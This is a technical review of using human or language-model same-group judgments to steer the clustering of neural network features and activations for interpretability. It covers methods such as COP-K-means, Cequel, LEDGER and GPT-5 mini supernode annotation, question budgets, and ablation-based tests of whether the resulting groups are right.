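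BACON assumes that the judge is equally likely to be wrong about every pair. Patron and colleagues note that people may make more mistakes on ambiguous pairs, which are often the ones BACON would select. When Nie and colleagues concentrated on doubtful texts, only about half of the language model's must-links were correct. The best pairs to ask about are uncertain for the algorithm but easy for the judge. Finding them would require an estimate of the judge's reliability on each pair.

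### Correct answers can make the result worse

The choice of pairs also matters when every answer is correct. In *Measuring Constraint-Set Utility for Partitional Clustering Algorithms*, Davidson, Wagstaff and Basu generated 1,000 random sets of 25 correct judgments for each of four data sets. They ran each algorithm from the same starting centres with and without the judgments. The table gives the share of sets of judgments that lowered the Rand index.

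| Data set | COP-K-means | PCK-means | Learned distance only | MPCK-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass fragments | 28% | 1% | 11% | 0% |
| Radar signals | 26% | 77% | 0% | 77% |
| Iris flowers | 29% | 19% | 36% | 36% |
| Wines | 38% | 34% | 87% | 74% |

Average scores hide this problem because the gains are often larger than the losses, but a researcher with only one set of judgments may still get a worse result.

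To explain the differences, Davidson and colleagues propose two measures. One, informativeness, is the share of judgments that the algorithm breaks when it clusters without them. For the features at 0, 1, 4, 6 and 7, k-means gives {0, 1} and {4, 6, 7}. This clustering already satisfies a must-link between 0 and 1 and a cannot-link between 1 and 4, so their informativeness is 0. If the cannot-link were a must-link, k-means would break one of the two judgments, and the informativeness would be 0.5.

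Coherence measures how far must-links and cannot-links avoid pulling the distance in conflicting directions. Each judgment is represented by a line between two items. A must-link and a cannot-link are coherent if neither line overlaps the other when projected onto it, and the coherence of a set is the share of its must-link and cannot-link combinations that are coherent. In the four-word example, a must-link between Paris and Parisian runs along the grammatical side, and a cannot-link between Paris and Rome runs along the city side. The lines are perpendicular, so the coherence is 1. If the cannot-link were between Rome and Roman, the lines would be parallel and the coherence would be 0, because the must-link would reduce the weight on grammar while the cannot-link would increase it. Both answers could still be correct, for instance if "Roman" referred to a typeface.

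Correct judgments can still mislead a clustering algorithm. Davidson and colleagues used MPCK-means to separate photographs of men's and women's faces, giving it two correct judgments at a time. The helpful sets had must-links between faces turned in different directions and cannot-links between faces turned the same way. Two such judgments raised the Rand index from 51.9% to over 65%. The harmful sets had must-links between faces turned the same way and cannot-links between faces turned in different directions. These judgments were right about gender, but they pushed the algorithm toward grouping the faces by direction.

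An interpretability researcher could apply the same idea by choosing pairs that differ in the property the clustering should ignore. For example, to group features by topic instead of function, the researcher could pair "Texas" with "say Texas", and "say Texas" with "say Georgia". This works only if the researcher already knows which property is likely to interfere.

The two measures are less useful for choosing questions, because both depend on the answers. Davidson and colleagues used coherence to discard sets of judgments once the answers were known, but dropping the less coherent half changed average scores by at most two percentage points. In *Limitations of Using Constraint Set Utility in Semi-Supervised Clustering*, Van Craenendonck and Blockeel later tested seven clustering methods on six data sets and found that adding correct judgments lowered accuracy in 45% of runs.

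They also tested how well two measures predict accuracy: a distance-based version of coherence, and consistency, which is roughly the opposite of informativeness. Across all six data sets together, accuracy correlated 0.75 with coherence and 0.66 with consistency. Within individual data sets, the correlations were between −0.19 and 0.20. The measures therefore identify data sets that are easy to cluster, but they don't help a researcher with one set of activations choose between sets of judgments.

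### What theory says about the number of questions

Ashtiani, Kushagra and Ben-David (2016), in *Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries*, prove that the number of questions can grow very slowly with the number of items. With $n$ items in $k$ groups and a judge who is always right, their algorithm needs on the order of

$$k^2\log k+k\log n$$

questions to recover every group with high probability. It asks about random items until it has enough from one group to estimate the group's centre. Then it sorts the remaining items by distance from that centre and looks for the point where the group ends. Each question halves the range that could contain this point, so about ten questions are enough for 585 features. The algorithm removes the group and repeats the process for the others.

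The search for a cut-off works only if every member of the group is closer to its centre than every outsider. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore assume a margin $\gamma>1$, such that

$$\gamma\, d(x,\mu_i)<d(y,\mu_i)$$

for every member $x$ of group $i$ and every item $y$ outside it, where $\mu_i$ is the group's centre. The shorter formula above treats the margin as fixed. In the full version, the first term is divided by $(\gamma-1)^4$, so a small margin can require an enormous number of questions.

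In the stretched four-word example, Paris and Parisian are each at distance 1 from their shared centre, and Rome and Roman are each at distance 1.41 from that same point. The theorem therefore covers the grouping by city, although k-means would choose the other grouping. If the grammatical side had length 10 instead of 2, the ratio of the distances would fall to 1.02, and the division would multiply the first term by about 6.5 million instead of 34.

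The irregular shapes of Dalvi and colleagues' BERT clusters suggest that activations may not have a margin. *Exact Recovery of Mangled Clusters with Same-Cluster Queries* (2020) allows each group to be stretched in its own directions, but the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Approximate Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries* (2017) drops the margin requirement and aims for a nearly optimal k-means grouping. Its bound on the number of questions doesn't depend on the number of items, but it grows with $k^9$, which is about 20 trillion for 30 groups.

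Li, Song and Zhang (2021), in *Learning to Cluster via Same-Cluster Queries*, object that the true groups may be very different from the best k-means grouping. Their algorithms don't assume that the two match, and don't need to know the number of groups. The algorithms estimate the centres of the main groups but can miss a small group near a large one. For example, they could easily miss a few "say Texas" features close to a large group of "Texas" features.

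An algorithm can also choose pairs without using distances. *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities* (2025) shows that the number of questions then has to grow roughly in proportion to $nk$ in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ the number of groups. For 585 features in 30 groups, $nk$ is 17,550. The paper also shows that the questions can be split into a few large batches, so several judges could work at once.

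### A question budget for 585 features

The following illustrative calculation assumes that 585 features fall into 30 equal groups, that every answer is correct, and that each question takes 20 seconds.

| Method | Questions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | About 50,000 | About 280 |
| Explore and Consolidate | 990 to 16,530 | 5.5 to 92 |
| Merging 60 small groups | 465 to 1,770 | 2.6 to 9.8 |
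| Merging 100 small groups | 505 to 4,950 | 2.8 to 27.5 |

About one random pair in 32 is a must-link, so 500 random questions would yield about 16 must-links. After 50,000 questions, one feature on average would still have no must-links.

Explore needs at least 435 questions to establish that 30 features all belong to different groups. Consolidate then needs between 1 and 29 for each of the other 555 features, depending on how well the distances predict the right group. With a limit of 500 questions, at most 65 of those features could be assigned to a group.

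Merging 60 small groups assigns every feature to a group and takes, in the best case, 30 must-links and the same 435 cannot-links. More concepts would require many more cannot-links. Confirming that 100 groups all differ takes 4,950 answers. Because COBRA asks about the closest pairs first, the researcher could skip some of these questions by stopping after a long run of "different" answers, but this might leave some concepts split.

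The researcher could use another 60 questions to check for mixed small groups, asking whether each group's central feature belongs with the member farthest from it. If the answer is no, the researcher could split that group.

Real judges would make mistakes, and merging is particularly vulnerable to them. In Pei and colleagues' birdsong study, people wrongly answered "same" for about 6% of the pairs from different groups. At that rate, 435 comparisons between different groups would produce about 28 false must-links. COBRA would ask fewer questions as groups merged, but it would never undo a wrong merge. Asking about a second pair of members before each merge would add roughly 50 questions and, if errors were independent, reduce the false must-links from 28 to about two. It would also block some correct merges, so more concepts would be split between groups.

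## Using a language model in place of the human judge

Even the fastest way of grouping 585 features by pair questions takes a person about two and a half hours, assuming no mistakes. A language model can answer the same questions in bulk very cheaply, so a researcher could ask each question several times, test doubtful merges with extra pairs, or group the whole set twice, once by topic and once by function.

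Researchers have used language models' pair judgments to steer the clustering of texts, but not of activations or features. Others have used language models to help group a network's features, but without pair questions or constrained clustering. Both lines of work therefore provide evidence about the language model as a judge, but only the first covers the clustering step and only the second covers a network's internals.

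### Cequel: pair judgments on a budget

*Cequel* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that clusters texts by asking a language model a limited number of questions. Wang and Yang's technical report explains the steps, using the system's earlier name, TECL.

Cequel starts from text embeddings. Let $s(a,b)$ be the cosine similarity of two texts and $d(a)$ the total similarity of text $a$ to all the texts. Cequel then looks for the pairs with the highest values of

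$$\frac{1}{d(a)}+\frac{1}{d(b)}$$

This is a quick estimate of how much a network of all the texts depends on the link between $a$ and $b$ to stay connected. In practice, it favours texts that resemble little else in the collection. How similar the two texts are does not affect it.

Cequel queries a language model about pairs or triplets of texts. For a pair, the model labels the two texts as belonging to the same category or not. For a triplet, it selects one of five answers: all three texts belong together, only one particular pair does (three options), or none do. These options exclude contradictory answers. Each answer labels all three pairs in the triplet, and no two triplets share more than one text, so Cequel never queries the same pair twice.

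Wang and Yang measure the budget in tokens. With a budget equal to the token count of the whole collection, Cequel can query about half as many pairs as there are texts, or about a third as many triplets. For 2,472 tweets, that means 1,236 pairs, which give one judgment each, or 824 triplets, which give three each, for a total of 2,472. The triplet questions cost less than two cents with GPT-4o mini.

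The table shows matched accuracy at this budget. All three columns use spectral clustering on the same embeddings.

| Texts (true groups) | No judgments | Pairs | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC headlines (5) | 84.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| Tweets (89) | 63.1% | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Questions to a bank (77) | 60.8% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| Reddit posts (50) | 56.6% | 57.0% | 57.8% |
| Requests to an assistant (10) | 52.6% | 56.2% | 57.9% |

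The scores aren't limited to held-out texts.

The results depended on which triplets were chosen. Random triplets gave 88.7% on the headlines and 67.3% on the tweets. The lowest-scoring triplets, made of the most typical texts, gave only 67.4% on the headlines, far below the result of clustering with no judgments.

Cequel also gives each judgment a weight, based on

$$\log\left(\frac{d(a)\,d(b)}{s(a,b)}\sum_x\frac{1}{d(x)}+1\right)$$

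The weight is high when the two texts are unlike each other but each resembles many other texts. A must-link between distant texts therefore counts for more, the opposite of Jia and colleagues' approach. On the tweets, the weights raised accuracy from 65.3% to 73.1%. On the headlines, they added less than a percentage point, and six other weighting formulas reduced accuracy from 90.4% to between 69% and 73%. A researcher clustering activations would have no labels with which to detect such a drop.

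Cequel needed few questions to outperform competing methods. With a tenth of the budget, or about 80 triplets for the tweets, it did better than the PCK-means method of Viswanathan and colleagues did with 20 times as much. Past a certain point, that PCK-means method became less accurate as the budget grew.

### Changing the distances instead

Cequel did much worse when other researchers tested it with a smaller judge. In *LEDGER*, Wang and Zhou (2026) ran several methods on seven text-clustering tasks, each with four kinds of embedding, using the small open model Gemma 4 E4B as the judge. Cequel scored below plain k-means in 16 of the 28 combinations. The table shows averages over the seven tasks for the embeddings that Wang and Yang used.

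| Method | Requests per task | Matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain k-means | None | 56.9% |
| Cequel | Up to 2,500 | 57.4% |
| ClusterLLM | Up to 256 | 63.3% |
| LEDGER | About 21,900 on average | 69.2% |

The weaker judge may explain part of Cequel's drop. Wang and Yang found little difference between four language models, but all four were large commercial ones. The table also suggests that a judge's answers help more when they change the distances between texts than when they are used only as constraints. However, LEDGER used far more questions, and its developers ran the comparison.

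*ClusterLLM* (2023) uses a language model to answer two kinds of question. The first is which of two texts is closer to a third, and the answers are used to fine-tune the embedding model. The second is whether two texts belong in the same group. ClusterLLM uses these answers to choose how fine the groups should be, by picking the level in a tree of nested clusters that agrees with them best. The method cost about $0.60 per data set. A researcher could use the second kind of question to decide where to cut a Ward tree of activations, which Dalvi and colleagues did by trial.

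LEDGER has the language model give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. It compares each text with its 60 nearest neighbours, ten per request, and links two texts if their score is at least 0.4. A neural network then learns a new position for each text, using the texts linked to it directly or through other texts. Removing the links lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on average. Replacing the scores with yes-or-no answers lowered it by only 0.8, so most of the information in the scores was apparently unnecessary.

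LEDGER also extends its judgments to unjudged texts. A second network learns to predict the new positions from the original embeddings alone. Wang and Zhou trained it on one set of texts and applied it to separate collections three to five times as large. With the three neural embeddings, accuracy on the unjudged texts was at most 5.1 points lower than on the judged ones. This kind of extension would be essential for activations, because a single model produces millions of them.

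### Grouping features with GPT-5 mini

The most direct way to use a language model on a network's internals is to have it group the features itself, without asking it about pairs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu gave GPT-5 mini a list of features from a diagram of Gemma 2 2B's computation and asked it to sort them into groups called supernodes.

GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five excerpts that activate it and the output tokens it most promotes and suppresses. The grouping then has three phases:

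1. GPT-5 mini reads the descriptions of the 50 features with the most influence on the output, and proposes named groups.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50. It puts each one in an existing group, leaves it ungrouped or, rarely, starts a new group.
3. It reviews the result, dropping irrelevant groups, merging equivalent ones and moving misplaced features.

The judge also receives the original prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens in every phase, so it can choose how fine the groups should be. For the Dallas question, it might merge the neighbouring states into one group but keep Texas separate.

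The process costs about 5 cents for a diagram of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. Doing the same by hand takes one to two hours. The low cost let Patel and colleagues annotate diagrams for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia and have another language model pick ten for people to read. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and groups about rivers were active even though the snippet never mentioned water.

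They also tested the method on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. For 97 of them, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. For two others, it missed the relevant features, and for the last, the diagram contained no relevant features.

A group's name is weak evidence because GPT-5 mini was given the question and could have inferred from it that Texas belonged in the answer. So Patel and colleagues changed the strength of these groups inside Gemma. Switching a group off made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made it more likely, whether or not Gemma's original answer was correct. This shows that the groups contain features that affect the correct answer's likelihood, but not that every feature in a group belongs there.

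### Scores that favour groups a model can describe

Patel and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini's groups are as interpretable as human ones. They compared the two sets of groups on 15 diagrams that people had already annotated. A language model wrote a description of each group based on its members' descriptions. A language model then took two tests. In feature detection, it had to find the one member of the group among ten feature descriptions. In text detection, it had to find which five of ten excerpts activate the group's features.

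| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The top-50 row is the fairest comparison, since those groups are about the same size as the human ones. GPT-5 mini leads by 14 points on feature detection, but this test is circular. GPT-5 mini sorted the features by their descriptions, so features in a group have similar descriptions. The people who made the other groups could also use the features' connections and their role in the prompt. Grouping two features for a reason that the descriptions leave out lowers their score on this test. Even random groups score twice as high as guessing,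 presumably because a summary of any group's members gives some information about them.

GPT-5 mini's lead disappears in text detection, which depends less on the descriptions because its candidates are real excerpts. Together, the two results suggest that GPT-5 mini's groups are easier to recognise than people's from feature descriptions and about equally easy to recognise from text. This is a narrower claim than saying that the model and people are equal as judges.

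The scores also depend on the wrong options, which in both tests all came from features that belonged to no group. When GPT-5 mini had seen every feature, these were features it had judged not to fit any group. When it had seen only 200, they included features that might well have fitted one. This difference probably explains much of the jump from 81.9% to 93.4%. Because no wrong option came from another group, the tests also don't check whether a feature in the "Texas" group should have been in the "Dallas" group, which is the kind of mistake a cannot-link would correct.

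Patel and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The automatic groups kept their large lead on feature detection, so the lead wasn't just a result of GPT-5 mini recognising its own style. But the other models scored the same groups with tests built from language-model descriptions, so the main problem remains.

A group can score well because it is coherent and easy to describe, yet not help anyone understand the computation. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two routes, one that works out exact single-digit sums and one that estimates the rough size of the total. When Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 additions, most of the resulting groups had names like "plus sign" or "digit tokens", and only 12 of 1,885 had names that referred to any part of this mechanism. Yet on 20 of these diagrams, feature detection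 was 87% and text detection 70%.

### Probe prompting

A language model can also help without doing the grouping. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) use one to write four or five short variations on a prompt, called probes. For the Dallas question, these include statements that Dallas is a city in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researchers then record where each feature responds in each probe, and fixed rules group the features based on these responses.

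A feature that always responds most strongly to "Texas" gets the name "Texas". A feature in the later layers that responds to words like "is" and "the" gets a name such as "Say (Texas)", after the content word it seems to promote. One such feature responds to "is" in the Dallas question, which doesn't indicate what it promotes. Across the probes it responds to "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so its name under the rules is "Say (capital)". Features with the same name and the same role form a group.

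The probes, unlike a feature's top excerpts, show what the feature does in the context the researcher cares about. They could also be useful in human pair questions, because a judge could compare how two features respond to the same five sentences.

For the Dallas question, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, while a human annotator had put 21 into five. To compare the two groupings, Birardi and Paulo took the questions for the 49 other states, suppressed the features for the original state and strengthened those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. Good groups should make the model answer "Austin". It did so for 40 states with the automatic Dallas groups and 38 with the human ones. Random features never produced that answer, and the most influential features, chosen regardless of meaning, produced it for at most six states.

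This is better evidence than the detection scores that a language model can do as well as people, since no language model judged the result. But it rests on one human-annotated diagram, and a difference of two states is too small to show which did better. Birardi and Paulo also tried different combinations of groups and counted a success if any of them worked.

The rules gave mixed results on other subjects. Swaps succeeded for 73% of pairs of US states and 78% of pairs of fictional characters and their authors, but only 42% of pairs of products and company founders and 19% of pairs of paintings and painters. The rules had been adjusted by hand on a few early examples. The list of function words is in English and didn't carry over cleanly to French.

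Any finished grouping implies a same-group or different-group judgment for every pair of features, even though neither this method nor GPT-5 mini's involves asking about pairs. If GPT-5 mini sorts 200 features into eight groups of 25, that gives 2,400 must-links and 17,500 cannot-links for well under a dollar. A researcher could use them as soft constraints and let human answers override them. The 19,900 judgments would not be independent, though, because putting a single feature in the wrong group makes 49 of them false.

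### What a human judge still adds

Whether a language model can stand in for a human judge depends on how often the two agree, and there is little evidence on this for features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used an odd-one-out task to test agreement between humans and language models. The judge sees five short excerpts, four of which activate a given SAE feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. The task requires no written description of the feature, so it avoids the circularity of the detection scores.

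On 56 features from a small language model, people found the odd one out 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to succeed on the same features as people, with a correlation of 0.85. In a smaller test with two human judges, the judges correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude correlated at 0.86 with one and 0.69 with the other.

These figures are encouraging, but Paulo and Belrose were their own human judges. The correlations also show only that people and the model find the same features easy or hard, not that they give the same answer to each question. And the task has a correct answer, because the feature either responds to an excerpt or doesn't, while there is no correct answer to whether "Texas" and "say Texas" belong together. For image networks, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a language model explained SAE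 features better than people did, but the comparison covers only two features. Nobody appears to have measured how often people and language models agree on pair questions about features.

A researcher could measure how often a person disagrees with the language model by answering a random sample of the questions it was given. If a person checks 100 of the model's must-links and disagrees with ten, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 6% and 17%, which is precise enough to choose between a high and a low penalty. The researcher should sample easy and difficult pairs separately, since the language model that supplied judgments for GPKMeans was much less reliable on doubtful texts.

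Asking a second language model is a weaker check. In Paulo and Belrose's test, the four larger models correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91, and with the human judge at 0.77 to 0.84. Models that do poorly on the same questions may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement could give false confidence.

Human time is probably best spent on the difficult pairs. Scores like LEDGER's make some of them easy to find, because a score near 0.5 means the model is unsure. People make mistakes on these pairs too, but they can look at more excerpts, ask what the prompt requires or say that the question makes no sense. They should also check some pairs the model was confident about, since they won't otherwise find its confident mistakes.

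Someone also has to decide what "same" means. Wang and Zhou tested three versions of LEDGER's instructions. The shortest, which only asked whether two texts belonged to the same class, gave an average accuracy of 67.1%. Accuracy rose to 70.7% when they added the source of the texts and a one-sentence definition of a class. For messages to a bank, for example, they defined a class as an issue that the support team would resolve in one step. Adding detailed rules about how fine the classes should be lowered the average to 69.1%.

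The differences were largest for 2,974 voice commands that could be grouped into 18 broad services or 59 specific requests. For the broad services, the three versions gave 63.3%, 72.9% and 67.3%. Wang and Zhou could tell which wording worked best because they had the correct groups. With features, a person would have to write the sentence, read some of the judgments it produced and decide whether they reflect the intended concept.

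## Testing whether the resulting groups are right

A grouping can be right in two senses. Its groups can match concepts that people recognise, and they can describe how the model works. Pair judgments mainly improve the match with people's concepts, and they can make the groups describe the model less accurately.

Researchers have tested groups and features from real networks in both ways, but apparently never groups formed under the guidance of people's pair judgments. The evidence therefore shows how to test a grouping, but not how well one guided by these judgments would do.

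### Matching people and describing the model

Suppose a model has two features that respond to text about Texas and two that respond to text about Georgia. In each pair, one feature raises the next-token score of the state's capital by 2, and the other lowers it by 2. Without human judgments, the clustering puts the two features that raise a score in one group and the two that lower a score in the other.

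A judge who sees only excerpts says that the Texas features belong together and that the Georgia features do too. With these two judgments as must-links, the algorithm groups the features by state. The adjusted Rand index between the algorithm's grouping and the judge's rises from −0.5 to 1.

The researcher then switches off the Texas group. If the effects add together, losing one feature lowers the score of "Austin" by 2 and losing the other raises it by 2, so the score stays the same. The researcher could conclude that these features don't matter, although each affects the answer. In the original grouping, switching off the first group would have lowered the scores of both capitals by 2. Arora and colleagues found many such opposing pairs when they clustered real neurons with standard methods.

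Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, describe each concept in an image network by two directions and test them separately. The first direction shows where in a picture the concept is present, and they test it against labels people have given to regions of pictures. The second shows how the prediction responds when there is more or less of the concept, and they check that it influences the prediction more than random directions do.

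### How much say people should have

The argument for putting human judgment first is that the groups are meant for people to understand, so a group that nobody can recognise explains nothing to them, even if it is accurate.

The data may also leave the choice open. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, note that the same SAE can find very different concepts in the same data when training starts from different random values. They also give a small example in which a network shows two values equally often. There may be two concepts, each with its own value, or a common concept that produces the first value two-thirds of the time and the second value otherwise, plus a rarer concept that always produces the second. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. But when the second value appears, the concept is certain under the first explanation,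 while the two concepts are equally likely under the other. When two descriptions fit the data equally well, people may as well choose the one they understand.

The objection to human supervision is that people may overlook or split concepts they don't share with the model. Dalvi and colleagues avoided predefined concepts for this reason, and thought BERT might learn relations between words that people can't understand. Their annotators found no meaning in some clusters. These clusters may be noise or reflect something real, but a judge would probably split them with cannot-links either way.

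One BERT cluster combines "Granny" and "Aunt" with "Maid" and "housekeeper". Dalvi and colleagues interpret this as a bias that BERT learned from its training data, because the cluster also includes "housekeeping" from a sentence that praises welfare staff and has nothing to do with women. A cannot-link between "Aunt" and "housekeeper" would correct what looks like an error and produce tidier groups, but it would also hide the bias.

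PCK-means treats judgments as soft constraints, so it can leave the cluster intact and report the broken cannot-link. This gives the researcher a list of pairs for which the human judgments conflict with the activations. COP-K-means produces no such list because it never breaks a judgment. A learned distance can also hide conflicts because it is fitted to the judgments, so the researcher should check for violations using the original distances too.

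When the clustering breaks a judgment, the cause may be a difference between human and model concepts, a mistake by the judge, or a distance that measures the wrong thing. A second judge can catch some mistakes. The researcher can also raise the penalty step by step and note when the algorithm first satisfies each judgment. This ranks the disagreements only roughly, because PCK-means can keep breaking a judgment even when satisfying it would give a better grouping.

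### Testing the match with people

The first test needs human judgments that the clustering algorithm hasn't used. In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), a language model names clusters of activations only after the clustering is finished, so the names can't influence the groups. When human judgments steer the clustering, they do influence the groups, so the researcher has to collect a second set of judgments for testing.

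These judgments should cover held-out items, because the COP-K-means experiments showed how much judged items can inflate a score. Some whole concepts should also be left out of the judgments used for supervision. Suppose people judge features from 24 US states and the researcher scores the groups for six other states. If those groups improve, the algorithm has learned something general from the judgments, such as to give topic more weight than grammar. Only a learned distance is likely to produce this improvement. PCK-means could even do worse on the six states, because the number of clusters is fixed and extra clusters for the judged states leave fewer for the rest.

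A good score still needs something to compare it with. Four baselines would each test a different explanation for an improvement.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same algorithm without judgments | The algorithm simply searches better than plain k-means |
| The judgments without clustering | The answers settle most of the scored pairs by themselves |
| Shuffled judgments | Any set of constraints would have helped |
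| Labels collected in the same human time | Pair questions are a poor use of people's time |

For the second baseline, the researcher can assign each held-out item to the group of its nearest judged item. If this does as well as the clustering, the clustering adds nothing.

It is fairer to shuffle the items than to swap "same" and "different" answers at random. Randomly swapped answers will contradict one another, so almost any real set will look good by comparison. If the judge linked Dallas with Houston and Houston with Austin, shuffling the items might link Atlanta with "plus sign" and "plus sign" with Monday. The judgments then have the same structure but concern the wrong items. The researcher can repeat this 100 times and check how often the shuffled judgments do as well as the real ones.

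Labeling items may be the hardest baseline to beat. At 20 seconds each, 500 pair questions take about 2.8 hours. In that time, a person working at the pace of Dutta and colleagues' annotators could label between 33 and 83 items, and comparing those labels would give 528 to 3,403 pair judgments. But 500 pair questions can cover more items, up to 1,000. No study of a network's internals appears to have run all four baselines.

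A judge can also test finished groups directly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet ten examples from each of two clusters and asked it which cluster a new example belonged to. All the clustering methods did about equally well, so the test didn't show which was better. Each question used a random pair of clusters, which probably made many questions easy. Using neighbouring clusters, such as those for Texas and Oklahoma, would be more informative.

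### Testing the effect on the model

To test whether a group of features describes the model, the researcher suppresses or amplifies the group inside the network and measures how the output changes. Suppressing the features usually means setting them to zero, and amplifying them means multiplying their strength. The output should change more than it does when the researcher alters other groups of the same size and strength, because removing almost anything from a network does some damage.

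Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran this test on Gemma 2 2B. They chose features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts for a task, then switched them off together on prompts the model had answered correctly. For comparison, they switched off 20 random sets of the same size whose features were active about as often and as strongly. The table shows the results for one of the three kinds of SAE they tested.

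| Task | Features switched off | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a sequence earlier | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Apply made-up labels to groups of words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Apply rules about fictional creatures | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The chosen features did more damage than the random sets in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although in one case the difference was small (95.7% against 98.3%).

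A fall in accuracy shows that a group matters, but not what it does. To test what it does, the researcher should write down a prediction before changing anything and check it on prompts that no judge has seen. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group should make "Austin" less likely after "The capital of Texas is", without changing how likely "Atlanta" is after "The capital of Georgia is". Amplifying the group should make "Austin" more likely.

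Such predictions usually have to depend on the prompt. Hoang and colleagues switched off single features on many prompts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If $v_i$ is the change on prompt $i$, scaled to length 1, then the consistency of a feature's effect over $n$ prompts is

$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k$$

A value near 1 means that the feature pushes the output in the same direction every time. Only 25 of the 10,632 features that help the model recall which country a city is in had one consistent direction, as did only three of the 239 features chosen from the four tasks in the table. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise the scores of different words. A researcher could reasonably predict that suppressing the feature will make the copied word less likely, whatever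 that word is, but predicting a fixed list of tokens would fail even if the group were good.

The prediction should also be specific, because a large change isn't necessarily a relevant one. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), suppressing a group of three related features produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs. Suppressing five unrelated groups, matched for the size of the change, produced it in none of 360. But the unrelated groups made 8% to 54% of outputs degenerate, compared with 4% for the related features, so someone who measured only degeneration would have picked an unrelated group. The evidence for the related group is narrow, since four of the seven outputs with placeholder text came from a single prompt about a recipe.

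If the group consists of activations instead of features, the researcher has no feature to switch off and has to choose a direction in which to push the activations. Doumanoglou and colleagues distinguish the direction that detects a concept from the direction that changes it. Suppose an activation is a pair of numbers equal to $\alpha(1,0)+\beta(1,1)$, where $\alpha$ is the amount of the concept and $\beta$ is unrelated background. Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly $\alpha$, so the direction $(1,-1)$ detects the concept. But adding $(1,-1)$ to the activation raises $\alpha$ by 2 and also lowers $\beta$ by 1. To change only the concept, the researcher has to add $(1,0)$. A direction that separates two clusters well can therefore be the wrong one for testing their effect.

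People can also predict the model's output from the groups. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), 14 annotators saw word clouds of the groups containing each film review's most influential word and guessed how a classifier had judged the review. The annotators agreed with one another much more when the groups came from the paper's method than when they came from ordinary clustering (a kappa of 0.86 against 0.59). They could identify the classifier's prediction even when it was wrong, so the groups contained information about the classifier beyond the sentiment of the words. A steered clustering that passed this test would be both understandable to people and informative about the model.

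Groups of SAE features need one more check, because a group may reflect the particular SAE it came from instead of the model. The researcher can train a second SAE from a different random start and look for the same group in it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends comparing the matched features' effects on the output as well as their directions. On the image network DINOv2, more of the matched pairs passed the output test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

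### Concepts that overlap or nest

COP-K-means and PCK-means put every item in exactly one group. Language models often work under the same rule. For example, a prompt in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) requires the model to assign every feature to exactly one cluster.

Features don't always fit this rule. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined the tokens on which two neurons both fire, and found that these tokens can share a meaning that neither neuron has alone. One such set consisted of farming terms, but the neuron that best fitted the description "farming terms" responded to everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. A grouping that assigns each neuron to only one group therefore has no group for farming terms.

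Concepts also form hierarchies. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,140 features, on the outputs of the image network CLIP. They used 500,000 pictures to build a hierarchy and another 500,000 to test it. They counted one feature as a parent of another if the first was active on at least roughly 90% of the pictures that activated the second, so "tennis" would be a parent of "tennis racket". A feature could have several parents.

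Two of the six kinds are Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to rebuild activations at several levels of detail at once. One varies how many features may be active, and the other varies the size of the dictionary. The table gives averages over three training runs. Its last column is the number of parent links divided by the number of features below the top level.

| Kind of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | At the third level or deeper | Parents per lower feature |
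|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Matryoshka, active features vary | 3,341 | 1,147 | 2.1 |
| Matryoshka, dictionary size varies | 1,012 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Features in separate sparsity groups | 974 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 0 | 1.0 |

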